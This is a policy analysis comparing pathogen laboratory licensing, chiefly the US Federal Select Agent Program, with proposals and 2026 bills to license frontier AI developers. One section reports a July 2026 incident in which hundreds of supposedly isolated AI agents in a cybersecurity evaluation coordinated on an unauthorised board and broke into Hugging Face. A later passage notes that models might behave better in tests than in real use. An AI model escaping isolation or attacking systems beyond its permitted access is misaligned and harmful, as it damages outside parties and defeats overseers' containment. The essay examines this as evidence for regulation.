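# Pathogen facility licensing as a model for licensing frontier AI developers

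## How pathogen licensing works and what frontier AI developers do

Pathogen facility licensing requires laboratories to get permission from a public authority before they hold or work with dangerous microbes and toxins. Typically the authority examines the laboratory before work begins, a named person in the laboratory is responsible for compliance, and inspectors return later to check. The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore all regulate pathogens in roughly this way, though the details differ greatly. Since 2023, some writers on AI policy have proposed similar duties for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability.

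The terms "licence" and "registration" overlap. A licence is permission that the law requires for an activity, and the authority can refuse, suspend or revoke it, or attach conditions to it. Registration is entry on an official list, and under some laws it only informs the authority. Registration under the US pathogen rules does much more, which is why *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the US programme for readers in AI policy, calls the process "essentially a form of licensing".

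### Why the US programme exists

The US rules grew out of two scares. In 1995 an Ohio man used the letterhead of a made-up laboratory to obtain plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Congress responded in 1996 with a law under which laboratories had to register before they shipped or received certain agents. A laboratory that already had such agents and never sent them anywhere did not have to register.

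In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, and five people died. The following year, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which extended federal control beyond shipping to possession and use. The health department's first rules under the Act, published that December in the Federal Register as *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), already included most of the current requirements: registration, security checks on people, safety and security plans, record keeping and inspections.

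Anderson-Samways and Acharya write that no national rules on using these agents existed before the programme, which is about right for possession and use. The 1996 law already governed transfers, although two of the former officials they interviewed had the impression that nothing did.

The result is the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which dates from 2003. Two agencies run it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in the health department, handles agents that threaten people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), in the agriculture department, handles those that threaten animals and crops. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals. The FBI does the background checks.

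### One laboratory's path through the US programme

A private university that wants to study *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, must register before it obtains a sample. The bacterium is a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on the US list, and belongs to Tier 1, the part of the list with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Under the current regulation, the eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration unless an exemption applies. Possession without one is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, according to the CDC. Some clinical and diagnostic laboratories are exempt, and the rules exclude small stocks of toxin. For botulinum neurotoxin, the limit in the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* is 1 milligram per principal investigator,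 the scientist who directs a project.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Application for Registration for Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents*, the university first emails the CDC, because this bacterium is on the health department's list. The email gives the university's name and address, the agent it wants and a short description of the work. It also names the university's responsible official, who will have the authority and duty to make sure the laboratory follows the rules. The programme assigns a contact, who sends back a temporary registration number and the identification numbers the official needs for the FBI check.

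That check is a search of electronic records for "restricted persons", whom a federal statute bars from select agents. It covers the responsible official and everyone who will have access to the bacterium. Because this university is private, the check also covers two parties that would be exempt at a public university: the institution itself and the managers in charge of the select agent work.

Meanwhile the university completes the application, Form 1, which has seven sections. The form describes the institution, lists the agents and the people, and sets out security and biosafety arrangements for the whole site. It then describes individual rooms, including floor plans, access controls, airflow and filters. In the final section the university enters what each principal investigator intends to do, with which agent and where, and this entry triggers scheduling of the inspection. Before the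 inspection, the university uploads its biosafety, security and incident response plans and, because the agent is Tier 1, an occupational health plan. The responsible official signs a statement that the information is accurate and the arrangements are already in effect, and a deputy may not sign instead for a first registration.

Inspectors then visit the university. Under the regulation, issue of the certificate "may be contingent upon inspection", but in the programme's application guidance an initial inspection is a normal step for every new applicant. If the inspectors find departures from the rules, the university corrects them and the inspectors close the inspection. The programme approves the registration and issues a permanent number only after that. The university still has no bacteria. To receive any, it must submit another form and get approval for the shipment.

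Approval can take years. The Federal Select Agent Program had 15 new applications under review in 2024, only three of which had arrived that year, according to its annual report for 2024. It approved seven, including one from 2019. The report doesn't explain the delays, and applicants may have caused some of them, for example by needing time to finish a building. A senior laboratory official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her researchers faced a wait of about a year.

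The university receives a narrow certificate, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes as approval for particular agents, activities, people and places. It covers one physical location, which can be a room or a group of buildings as long as the responsible official can do the job there. The university must comply with the rules for every agent on its registration, even those it doesn't have in stock.

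Two years later the university decides to work on plague as well, which requires an amendment. The responsible official submits the relevant pages of Form 1, and the programme may ask for more documents or inspect again. The university may not start until it receives approval. The rules require approval for every change, but the programme's online system lets laboratories make some updates themselves, such as a new name for the institution or a revised list of strains. New staff still have to wait for clearance. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments that required its review, and more than four-fifths of them added, changed or removed a description of the work. Most exchanges between laboratories and the regulator are therefore about changes to work that already has permission.

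A certificate lasts three years at most. About 60 days before it expires, the responsible official requests renewal and signs the certification again, and renewal normally involves another full inspection. The programme approved only 21 renewals in 2024, far below a third of its registrants, so more certificates must expire in other years. A laboratory that wants to leave the programme must document that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered holder. The programme can also suspend or revoke a registration, though it did neither in 2024.

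FSAP supervises a small population. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered entities, 119 of them with Tier 1 agents, and 8,902 people with approved access. Universities made up 36% of the entities, state and local government bodies 29% and commercial firms 17%. These numbers may have changed since, because a rule in the Federal Register (2024) removed three *Brucella* species from the list from January 2025. Laboratories for which the CDC is the lead agency had registered those three agents more often than any others.

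### How other countries arrange it

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (HPTA) of 2009 requires a person to get a licence before possessing, using, producing, storing, importing or otherwise handling the human pathogens and toxins it covers. These include many ordinary disease-causing microbes that are not on the US list. A single licence can authorise several of these activities. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, applicants must assess the risks of their work and plan how to control them, and this duty extends to newly engineered pathogens. For a subset of the pathogens and toxins, called security sensitive biological agents, people generally also need a government security clearance before they may have access.

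In the UK, one laboratory can fall under several laws at once. It needs a licence under the Specified Animal Pathogens Order to work with listed animal pathogens. Under the contained-use regulations for genetically modified organisms, it must notify the authorities of its premises and its riskier projects, and for the highest risk classes it must also wait for consent. Schedule 5 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lists pathogens and toxins that matter for security. Anyone who keeps them must notify the Home Office, and the police can then demand better security or the names of the people with access.

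Australia's scheme, under the National Health Security Act 2007, also uses the phrase "security sensitive biological agents", for a short list in two tiers. The scheme is more a register than a licence. A laboratory that handles a listed agent reports this to the federal health authorities, who enter the laboratory on a national register, and it must then meet binding standards. Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act of 2005 is closer to a licence, and sorts agents into schedules by danger. Holders of the most dangerous agents need official approval to possess them, while for milder agents the controls mainly cover import and large-scale production.

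| Regime | What it covers | Who decides | Who is named | Who inspects | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: FSAP | Possession, use and transfer of select agents | CDC or APHIS | Responsible official | CDC and APHIS | Expiry, withdrawal, suspension or revocation |
| Canada: HPTA | Listed activities with human pathogens and toxins | Health minister, through the Public Health Agency | Biological safety officer | Federal inspectors | Expiry, suspension or revocation |
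| UK: animal pathogens order | Possession and handling of listed animal pathogens | Agriculture ministries | Licence holder | Health and Safety Executive | Expiry or revocation |
| UK: genetic modification rules | Premises and riskier projects (notification, sometimes consent) | Health and Safety Executive with environment authorities | The notifier | Health and Safety Executive | Order to suspend or stop the work |
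| UK: Schedule 5 | Keeping or using listed pathogens and toxins (notification) | Home Office | Occupier of the premises | Police | Order to dispose of the material |
| Australia | Handling of security sensitive agents (registration) | Federal health authorities | Responsible officer | Federal inspectors | Removal from the register after disposal |
| Singapore | Possession, import and production, by schedule | Health authorities | Biosafety coordinator | Health authorities' officers | Suspension or revocation of approval |

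### How developers make and use a frontier model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. The definition of frontier models includes "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, such as a model that only predicts how toxic a chemical is, even if they are dangerous.

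Most of these models are first trained to predict text. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which start out more or less random. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This makes p larger. The software repeats this over an enormous body of text and computer code, on thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. Nobody programs in the individual skills that result, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that a model can develop capabilities its developer did not expect.

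In a second stage of training, developers turn the text predictor into something people can use. They train it on examples of good answers, on human or automated ratings, and on tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. They also teach it to refuse certain requests.

Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run the model and can usually train it further. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, although the largest models still need several high-end chips working together.

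Developers test models during training and again before release. Some tests measure general ability. Others check whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, and whether people can reliably control it. Outside experts sometimes take part. These tests consist largely of giving the model tasks and grading what it does, so the results depend on the tasks, the tools the model has and the testers' effort.

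A company's staff can use a model before any customer does and before the public knows it exists. They may have it write software, run experiments or help build the next model.

Deployment means putting a model into use, though in policy writing the word often refers only to release outside the company. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and let people use the model through a chatbot or an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests and receives answers. The developer can then watch for misuse, block an account, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. A model's capabilities may also change after release, because users find new ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information turns up.

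Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Anderljung and colleagues call this "open-source" even where a licence restricts what users may do, though many programmers would reserve that term for releases without such restrictions. People who download the model can run it on their own machines, retrain it and pass it on. The developer can stop offering the file, but it can't delete copies that others already have.

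## The argument for licensing AI development as pathogen work is licensed

The argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI development can do serious harm before a developer sells or releases anything.
2. Few organisations do this work, so a regulator could keep track of all of them.
3. Governments can recruit inspectors who understand it.
4. Licensing has reduced the risks of pathogen research.

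Anderljung and colleagues make most of the case that models can cause harm before release, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya provide most of the evidence about inspectors and the results of pathogen licensing. If models were dangerous only after release, governments could license releases and leave research alone. If pathogen licensing had achieved nothing, there would be little reason to copy it, even if the two fields were very similar.

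### Harm before release

Governments usually license the sale or wide use of a finished product. They less often require approval during development, but Anderljung and colleagues give two American examples: experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and the select agent programme (FSAP). In both cases the research itself involves something dangerous. A laboratory official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that cars and financial products do harm once people use them, whereas a select agent is a risk as soon as a laboratory handles it.

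An unreleased AI model could also cause harm because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, someone could steal or leak it. Developers also use models internally and give them to paid testers well before a wide release, so development overlaps with deployment. A company might even never release a model, but use it to create intellectual property and sell that. A licence to develop could therefore require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues think licensing suits only the highest-risk work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They did not propose it for the models of 2023.

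This was mostly a prediction when they wrote, but an incident in July 2026 provides a test. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks with software tools. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

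This is good evidence for the premise because a test harmed an outside company, with no customer involved. A rule that applied only when OpenAI offered a model to the public would not have covered the test. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after the victim disclosed it, so a duty to report incidents would have produced a late report.

The incident supports rules on how developers test and use their models in-house more than it supports a permit to train, though. It happened because OpenAI ran models with tools, and it provides little evidence about the danger of training or storing a model. A thief can copy stored weights, but they do nothing until someone runs them, whereas a tube of plague bacteria can infect a careless technician.

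It is also unclear whether a licence would have prevented the break-in. The agents were supposedly isolated, and a licence application would presumably have described them that way. Somebody would have had to test the isolation, or at least examine closely how it worked, to find the gap.

### The number of organisations

FSAP supervises few laboratories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the number at 276 in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), and by the end of 2024 it was 230. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether a system like US drug approval could work for frontier models, and they suspect that such a system depends partly on the industry having few firms. AI seems to meet that condition for now, since the companies that build foundation models are generally well known and the rising cost of training may keep their number small. Large training runs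 also need large data centres, whose operators could notice a run that a developer had failed to report.

Carpenter and Ezell are less sure that this will last. Better algorithms could let smaller organisations train comparable models, and people can improve a model substantially after training. The companies that deploy a model often did not train it, and may lack the expertise or access to test it properly. Developers may also set up in countries with weaker rules.

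Licensing can itself keep a field small. A former FSAP inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that most researchers avoid select agents because of the regulatory burden, and she recalled a professor of infectious diseases who had refused to work with them for that reason. If she is right, the small number of registered laboratories is partly a result of the rules, not just a precondition for them.

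In AI, that effect would favour the leading companies. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, warn that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and they suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would license only the highest-risk models, partly because of that risk to competition.

### Recruiting inspectors

FSAP is decent evidence that a government can staff an inspectorate in a difficult technical field. Most laboratory representatives GAO interviewed thought the inspectors generally had the right expertise. The vast majority of inspectors had advanced degrees, and many had doctorates in microbiology or veterinary medicine. In August 2017 the CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11, up from seven in 2015. Together, the two agencies had about one position for every four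 or five laboratories.

APHIS inspectors generally spent 50% to 75% of their time travelling, and APHIS gave one security specialist the extra job of reviewing ventilation systems, which was outside his field. Internal reviews at both agencies found that inspectors varied in skill, approach and knowledge of the regulations. Several laboratory representatives complained that some inspectors had presented their own idea of best practice as a legal requirement. Inspectors wanted more training in new laboratory techniques but could rarely attend outside conferences.

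The interviews in Anderson-Samways and Acharya contain similar complaints. One former inspector said that some recruits arrived straight from university and started work after five days of training. The laboratory official, who had been an inspector herself, said that people who join the CDC lose touch with hands-on research and become administrators.

FSAP also had a problem with independence, because both departments that run it have laboratories that it regulates. APHIS inspects the CDC's laboratories, but its inspectors sometimes relied on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge, which GAO saw as a possible conflict of interest.

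Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that a well-funded federal body could inspect AI developers well if it trained its inspectors continuously and took outside advice. But they doubt that it could hire people of the same calibre as pathogen inspectors. Much of the life sciences depends on public money, and the US government runs important research institutions in the field. Salaries there are probably closer to a regulator's, while AI companies pay far more. Anderljung and colleagues add that a regulator which knows much less than the industry may end up serving the industry's interests.

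Government AI safety institutes would be a better test of this premise than FSAP, because they have to recruit from the same pool as the developers. The UK set up the first one, and the United States, Japan and Canada followed. However, a team that tests models is smaller than an inspectorate with legal powers. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

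### Whether licensing has made laboratories safer

Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge that FSAP has probably reduced risk. They used documents and interviews with three former CDC officials, all with experience as inspectors. One had since moved to a senior post at a laboratory that FSAP inspects. All three thought the registration process was effective. Their testimony is useful because they know the system, but as former staff they are not neutral, and two of them also reviewed the draft for accuracy.

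The main figure in the study is that FSAP suspended or revoked 10 registrations from 2003 through 2016, when it had about 300 registered entities. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call this a "reasonably high proportion". The comparison mixes a 14-year total with a headcount for a single year, however. Assuming about 300 entities throughout, the yearly rate is:

10 ÷ (14 × 300) ≈ 0.0024

The sanction rate is about 0.24% per entity per year, or one sanction for every 420 years of laboratory operation. Using GAO's count of 276 laboratories gives 0.26%. Both figures are rough because the number of registered entities changed over the period.

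It is impossible to tell from the number alone whether one sanction in 420 years is a lot or a little. Sanctions might be rare because laboratories behave well, because inspectors miss things, or because officials prefer to get problems fixed quietly. A rise could mean that laboratories had become more dangerous or that inspectors had become stricter. The count also leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal, and deterring them could be the system's most important effect. Anderson-Samways and Acharya reasonably infer from the 10 cases that some laboratories would take risks without supervision, but the cases don't show that 10 accidents, or any particular number, would otherwise have happened.

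Attacks are even harder to count. Suppose that without regulation an attack would happen at random about once every ten years. The chance of 14 years without one would then be e^(−1.4), or about 25%, so even if no attacks occurred in that period, it would be weak evidence that the rules had worked.

The figures on restricted experiments, which FSAP forbids without specific approval, are more informative. One example is deliberately giving a select agent resistance to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. Between January 2014 and December 2021, laboratories sent the CDC 113 requests for experiments that might fall under the rule. Twenty met the definition, and the CDC denied eight of those because they could have compromised the control of disease in humans. The CDC therefore stopped about one specific dangerous experiment a year before it began.

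Nobody knows whether the experiments in the eight denied requests would have gone wrong, or whether the scientists would have gone ahead without the rule. But 93 of the 113 requests concerned work that turned out not to be restricted, which suggests that laboratories asked when in doubt and that the rule changed behaviour, at least among those that asked. Only nine entities, 3% of those registered, were proposing or conducting restricted research.

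Laboratories under federal supervision have nonetheless had a series of failures. In 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories, the army's Dugway site, had mistakenly shipped live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Anderson-Samways and Acharya write that the laboratory ignored its own tests, which had shown that the treatment meant to kill the bacteria had not worked well enough. A private laboratory repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a federal training centre from 2011 onwards. In 2014 officials found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room at a government laboratory, and no register can list material that its holder has forgotten about. According to GAO, none of the three incidents caused an infection, severe illness or death.

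Official counts of such incidents are also incomplete. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories: Improved Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens Needed to Mitigate Risk* examined cases like the anthrax shipments, in which a laboratory wrongly believes it has made a pathogen harmless. FSAP knew of 10 such cases from 2003 through 2015, and GAO found 11 more. FSAP's count was low partly because its reporting forms did not require laboratories to identify this kind of incident.

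Better evidence would compare accident rates before and after licensing, or between laboratories inside and outside the system. It would be hard to assemble because, for security reasons, FSAP doesn't publish the locations of registered laboratories, the agents they hold or the details of violations. The period before licensing is also a poor baseline, because the 1996 law already controlled transfers.

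On balance, FSAP has plausibly made laboratories safer, though how much safer is unknown. The denied experiments are the best evidence that it has.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe their evaluations as their own judgements on the evidence they could find in the time available, and their lessons for AI as tentative. They add that some of the lessons, such as a licensing regime, don't rest on evidence from FSAP at all, but are ideas that AI experts already had reason to favour and for which FSAP happens to be an interesting model. Later in the study they write more confidently that FSAP's effectiveness "implies that an AI licensing regime could indeed work", but their earlier caution fits their evidence better.

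### What licensing costs researchers

The most obvious drawback is delay. A new applicant may wait about a year for registration, and laboratory representatives told GAO that approval of a major change to a facility could also take a year or more. One laboratory lost a grant because the programme took over a year to approve the amendment it needed. In 2016 the CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to issue inspection reports and missed its 30-day target about 27% of the time. A late report can make a laboratory less safe, because the laboratory may wait for it before fixing a problem.

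The other complaint about the rules is their cost. Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015), a literature review that Anderson-Samways and Acharya draw on, reports a 2004–2005 survey of select agent researchers. About 40% said they had to spend research funds on required security upgrades, and over 20% said the regulations were affecting their ability to collaborate at home and abroad. The survey may overstate today's burden because it dates from the programme's first years, when many laboratories were presumably paying for such upgrades for the first time.

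Scientific collections have also been destroyed because it wasn't clear whether a microbe belonged to a listed species. By 2016, there were 13 documented cases.

Two of the three interviewees worried that the new rules had made research on defences against biological weapons harder. Morse found the evidence on whether the rules held back useful science contradictory and called for more analysis. The rules did not stop the field from growing, since GAO had earlier reported that high-containment laboratories multiplied in the years after 2001. New federal money for biodefence probably explains much of that growth, and nobody can say how much more research there would have been under lighter rules.

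For AI, the delays look more worrying than the spending. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that took a year over each decision would be ruling on models that had already been replaced. Anderljung and colleagues also fear that regulation could burden research on making AI reliable and safe. This resembles the complaint about biodefence, where people working on protection need access to the dangerous material.

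### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

The most developed criticism of the general idea considers a system modeled on drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They think the conditions for such a system may not yet exist in AI, but they don't call it impossible. FSAP mainly checks people, premises and precautions instead, so some of their objections apply less strongly to it.

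Data on a drug can be pooled from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but an AI model keeps changing. Its developer trains it further, customers connect it to other software, and any of these changes can alter the risk. A regulator that approves models would have to decide when a modified model needs fresh approval. Pathogen licensing partly solves this problem by attaching the permission to an organisation, a place and a set of activities, and handling changes as amendments. Reviewing those amendments is laborious. In 2024 the US Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) reviewed and approved about four for each registered entity.

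Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacle may be that nobody can measure the relevant risks. Drug regulators know where to look for most of the harm a drug might do, and they have established measurements and statistics for harms such as liver damage. For AI, the probabilities of serious harm are unknown, and some may be harms nobody has thought of. Testers tend to look for harms they can imagine. As a warning, Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models might also behave better in a test than in real use.

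FSAP requires locks, trained staff and emergency plans, and checks that they exist, without calculating the probability that a given laboratory will leak. An AI regulator could do the same with security and isolation. But pathogen inspectors can rely on long experience of how to contain bacteria, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that AI developers don't yet have equally reliable knowledge about their agents. So a narrower form of the objection remains, which is that a regulator needs to know which precautions work, even if it doesn't need to know how likely a disaster is.

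AI development is also harder for a regulator to observe than drug development. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, funders and outside scientists. AI companies do much of their testing in private, document it unevenly and have commercial reasons to share little. Even drug regulators struggle with follow-up. Of the 85 follow-up studies that companies promised for new drugs approved in the US in 2008, they had completed only 26 five years later. One reply is that regulation can make companies easier to observe. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that regulated firms set up compliance departments because the law requires it, and that these departments produce the records regulators rely on.

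They also describe an incentive in drug regulation that could carry over well to AI. A drug company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator because it will need approval for a stream of new products. AI developers, with their frequent releases, would have the same incentive.

Enforcement is the other obstacle that Carpenter and Ezell rank among the greatest, because a developer might conceal a model or move its work abroad. They reply in part that computing providers could detect large training runs, and that international competition doesn't always weaken standards. European drug regulation, for example, used to be looser than American regulation and became stricter over time. But they think AI would need much closer international agreement than medicines do, because harm from a model could spread easily.

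One of their points strengthens the case for early licensing. A drug that fails in development usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will steal and use it. An abandoned AI model could still be stolen and run, so they ask whether developers should need approval before any release, either for a large training run or for operating a large data centre.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and learning from them. American drug law grew this way. A 1906 statute let the government remove drugs from the market, and the law began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from and could arrive while regulators are still learning. US pathogen law also advanced in steps, each after an incident. Anderson-Samways and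 Acharya take this as a sign that comparably strict rules for AI may have to wait for a similar "warning shot".

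## Licences, registers and emergency orders in AI laws and proposals

Two bills on frontier AI reached the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If the attack was a warning shot, it didn't lead to licensing, because neither bill would make a developer get permission before training or releasing a model. The word "licensing" still comes up constantly in the debate, and people use it for instruments that work quite differently:

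- A developer licence is permission for a company to do certain work at all, and the authority can refuse it.
- Model approval is a separate decision about each model, before training or before release.
- A register tells the authority who is doing the work. The authority has to accept a complete filing, whatever it thinks of the company.
- A verifier licence goes to a private body that checks developers. The developers themselves need no permission.
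- A stop power lets officials or a court halt a particular model. Until they use it, the developer may carry on.

The US select agent programme (FSAP) works like a developer licence combined with a power to order work to stop, and its reviews of registration amendments serve part of the purpose of model approval. It has no equivalent of a verifier licence, because the CDC and APHIS send their own inspectors.

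### The licensing calls of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take licences away. When senators asked where to draw the line, he suggested, among other thresholds, a model that could help create novel biological agents. He didn't offer pathogen law as a template, however, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as his precedent for international rules.

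That September the subcommittee's two leading members, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for legislation. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. This registration was a developer licence, conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit applicants. The structure is close to FSAP's, but the senators didn't cite pathogen rules.

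Congress never enacted the framework. In 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill that would instead require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. Federal policy had meanwhile moved away from licensing. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that its consistent theme over the two years to mid-2026 was helping the United States win the AI race.

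### Proposals to license developers

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out one of the most detailed licensing designs. Government AI safety institutes would become regulators that issue three kinds of licence, including training and compute licences. A developer would need a training licence for a model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, and would have to submit plans for reducing its risks and shutting it down. Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. A data centre exactly at that limit would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the compute licence would cover sites much too small to train such a model quickly.

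Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence, granted automatically if their changes brought no significant gain in capability. This licence would cover changes made after the original approval, which FSAP handles through amendments, and automatic approval could spare the regulator much of the reviewing. An AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and capabilities that matter for licensing, so it would presumably also decide which gains are significant.

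ControlAI also wants prohibitions that would apply even to models below the compute threshold. One would bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, it would outlaw current practice, because developers already use models to help build the next ones. A company that broke a prohibition could lose its licences, and the regulator could delete its systems and pursue it criminally. Pathogen law relies much less on bans, and FSAP allows even restricted experiments with specific approval. ControlAI builds on the commitments that governments and companies made at the AI summits of 2023 and 2024, and cites no pathogen law.

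Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, published a different licensing plan on 1 October 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter, modelled on national bank oversight. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, compared with every three years for a select agent certificate. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, so the plan combines a developer licence with model approval.

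Its conditions go far beyond safety. A company could own AI systems or AI infrastructure but not both, and its board would include a union representative. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't clear how many businesses would need a charter. Congress would also vote on each large company, which is very different from an inspector judging whether a laboratory's precautions are adequate.

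Other members of Congress would start with a prohibition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a bill that Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce. The bill would ban models that can improve themselves until a set of federal safeguards is in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Depending on its details, such a ban could become a licensing scheme, since officials would eventually have to decide what to authorise.

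### Registered developers and licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed bill in the House of Representatives, has a registration clause worded like a licensing requirement, but it gives officials no power to refuse a statement. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, a large frontier developer would have to file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department, renew it every year and pay a fee. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about safety. The developer could proceed once it had filed and paid, whereas a laboratory that wants to hold plague bacteria has to describe its rooms, staff and experiments and then wait for a decision.

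The penalty for working without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, so a full year's fine would be at most about 1% of its average annual spending. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

Other parts of the bill are more demanding. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents. The largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that judges both whether a developer's precautions are adequate and whether the developer follows them.

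Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO holds the licence. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would check that developers correct problems. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the IVO verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the failure and the developer ignored its advice.

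The bill's arrangement is similar to the CDC licensing private inspection firms and letting laboratories choose among them. It might ease the recruitment problem that worried Anderson-Samways and Acharya, since a private firm can pay more than a government agency. But each developer would choose the body that judges it, and the bill relies on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of revocation to keep that body impartial.

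There may also be too few verifiers. The duty to retain one begins a year after the Commerce Department first licenses an IVO with capacity for a client, so if nobody qualifies, it never begins. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that there is no healthy market for such organisations today. Under ARI's plan, government staff, including a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would conduct all the examinations at first. Accredited private verifiers could take over part of the work later. Developers would not need permission to operate, but the inspectors would be more like FSAP's than those in any of the other proposals.

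The FRONTIER Act does not mention select agents. It borrows only one thing from public health law, a definition of "willful misconduct", which is the only ground on which an injured person could sue an IVO over a catastrophe. That definition comes from the statute that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency products from lawsuits. State laws are a more likely model for the bill, which grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the draft's provisions drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

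Those laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three focus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California and New York also require reports of serious safety incidents. New York adds a register, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date its law takes effect. The Illinois law differs mainly in its independent audits, which the federal draft builds on, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. None of the three requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. California's law includes biological weapons among the catastrophes a developer must plan for, but that does not mean the law is modelled on pathogen regulation.

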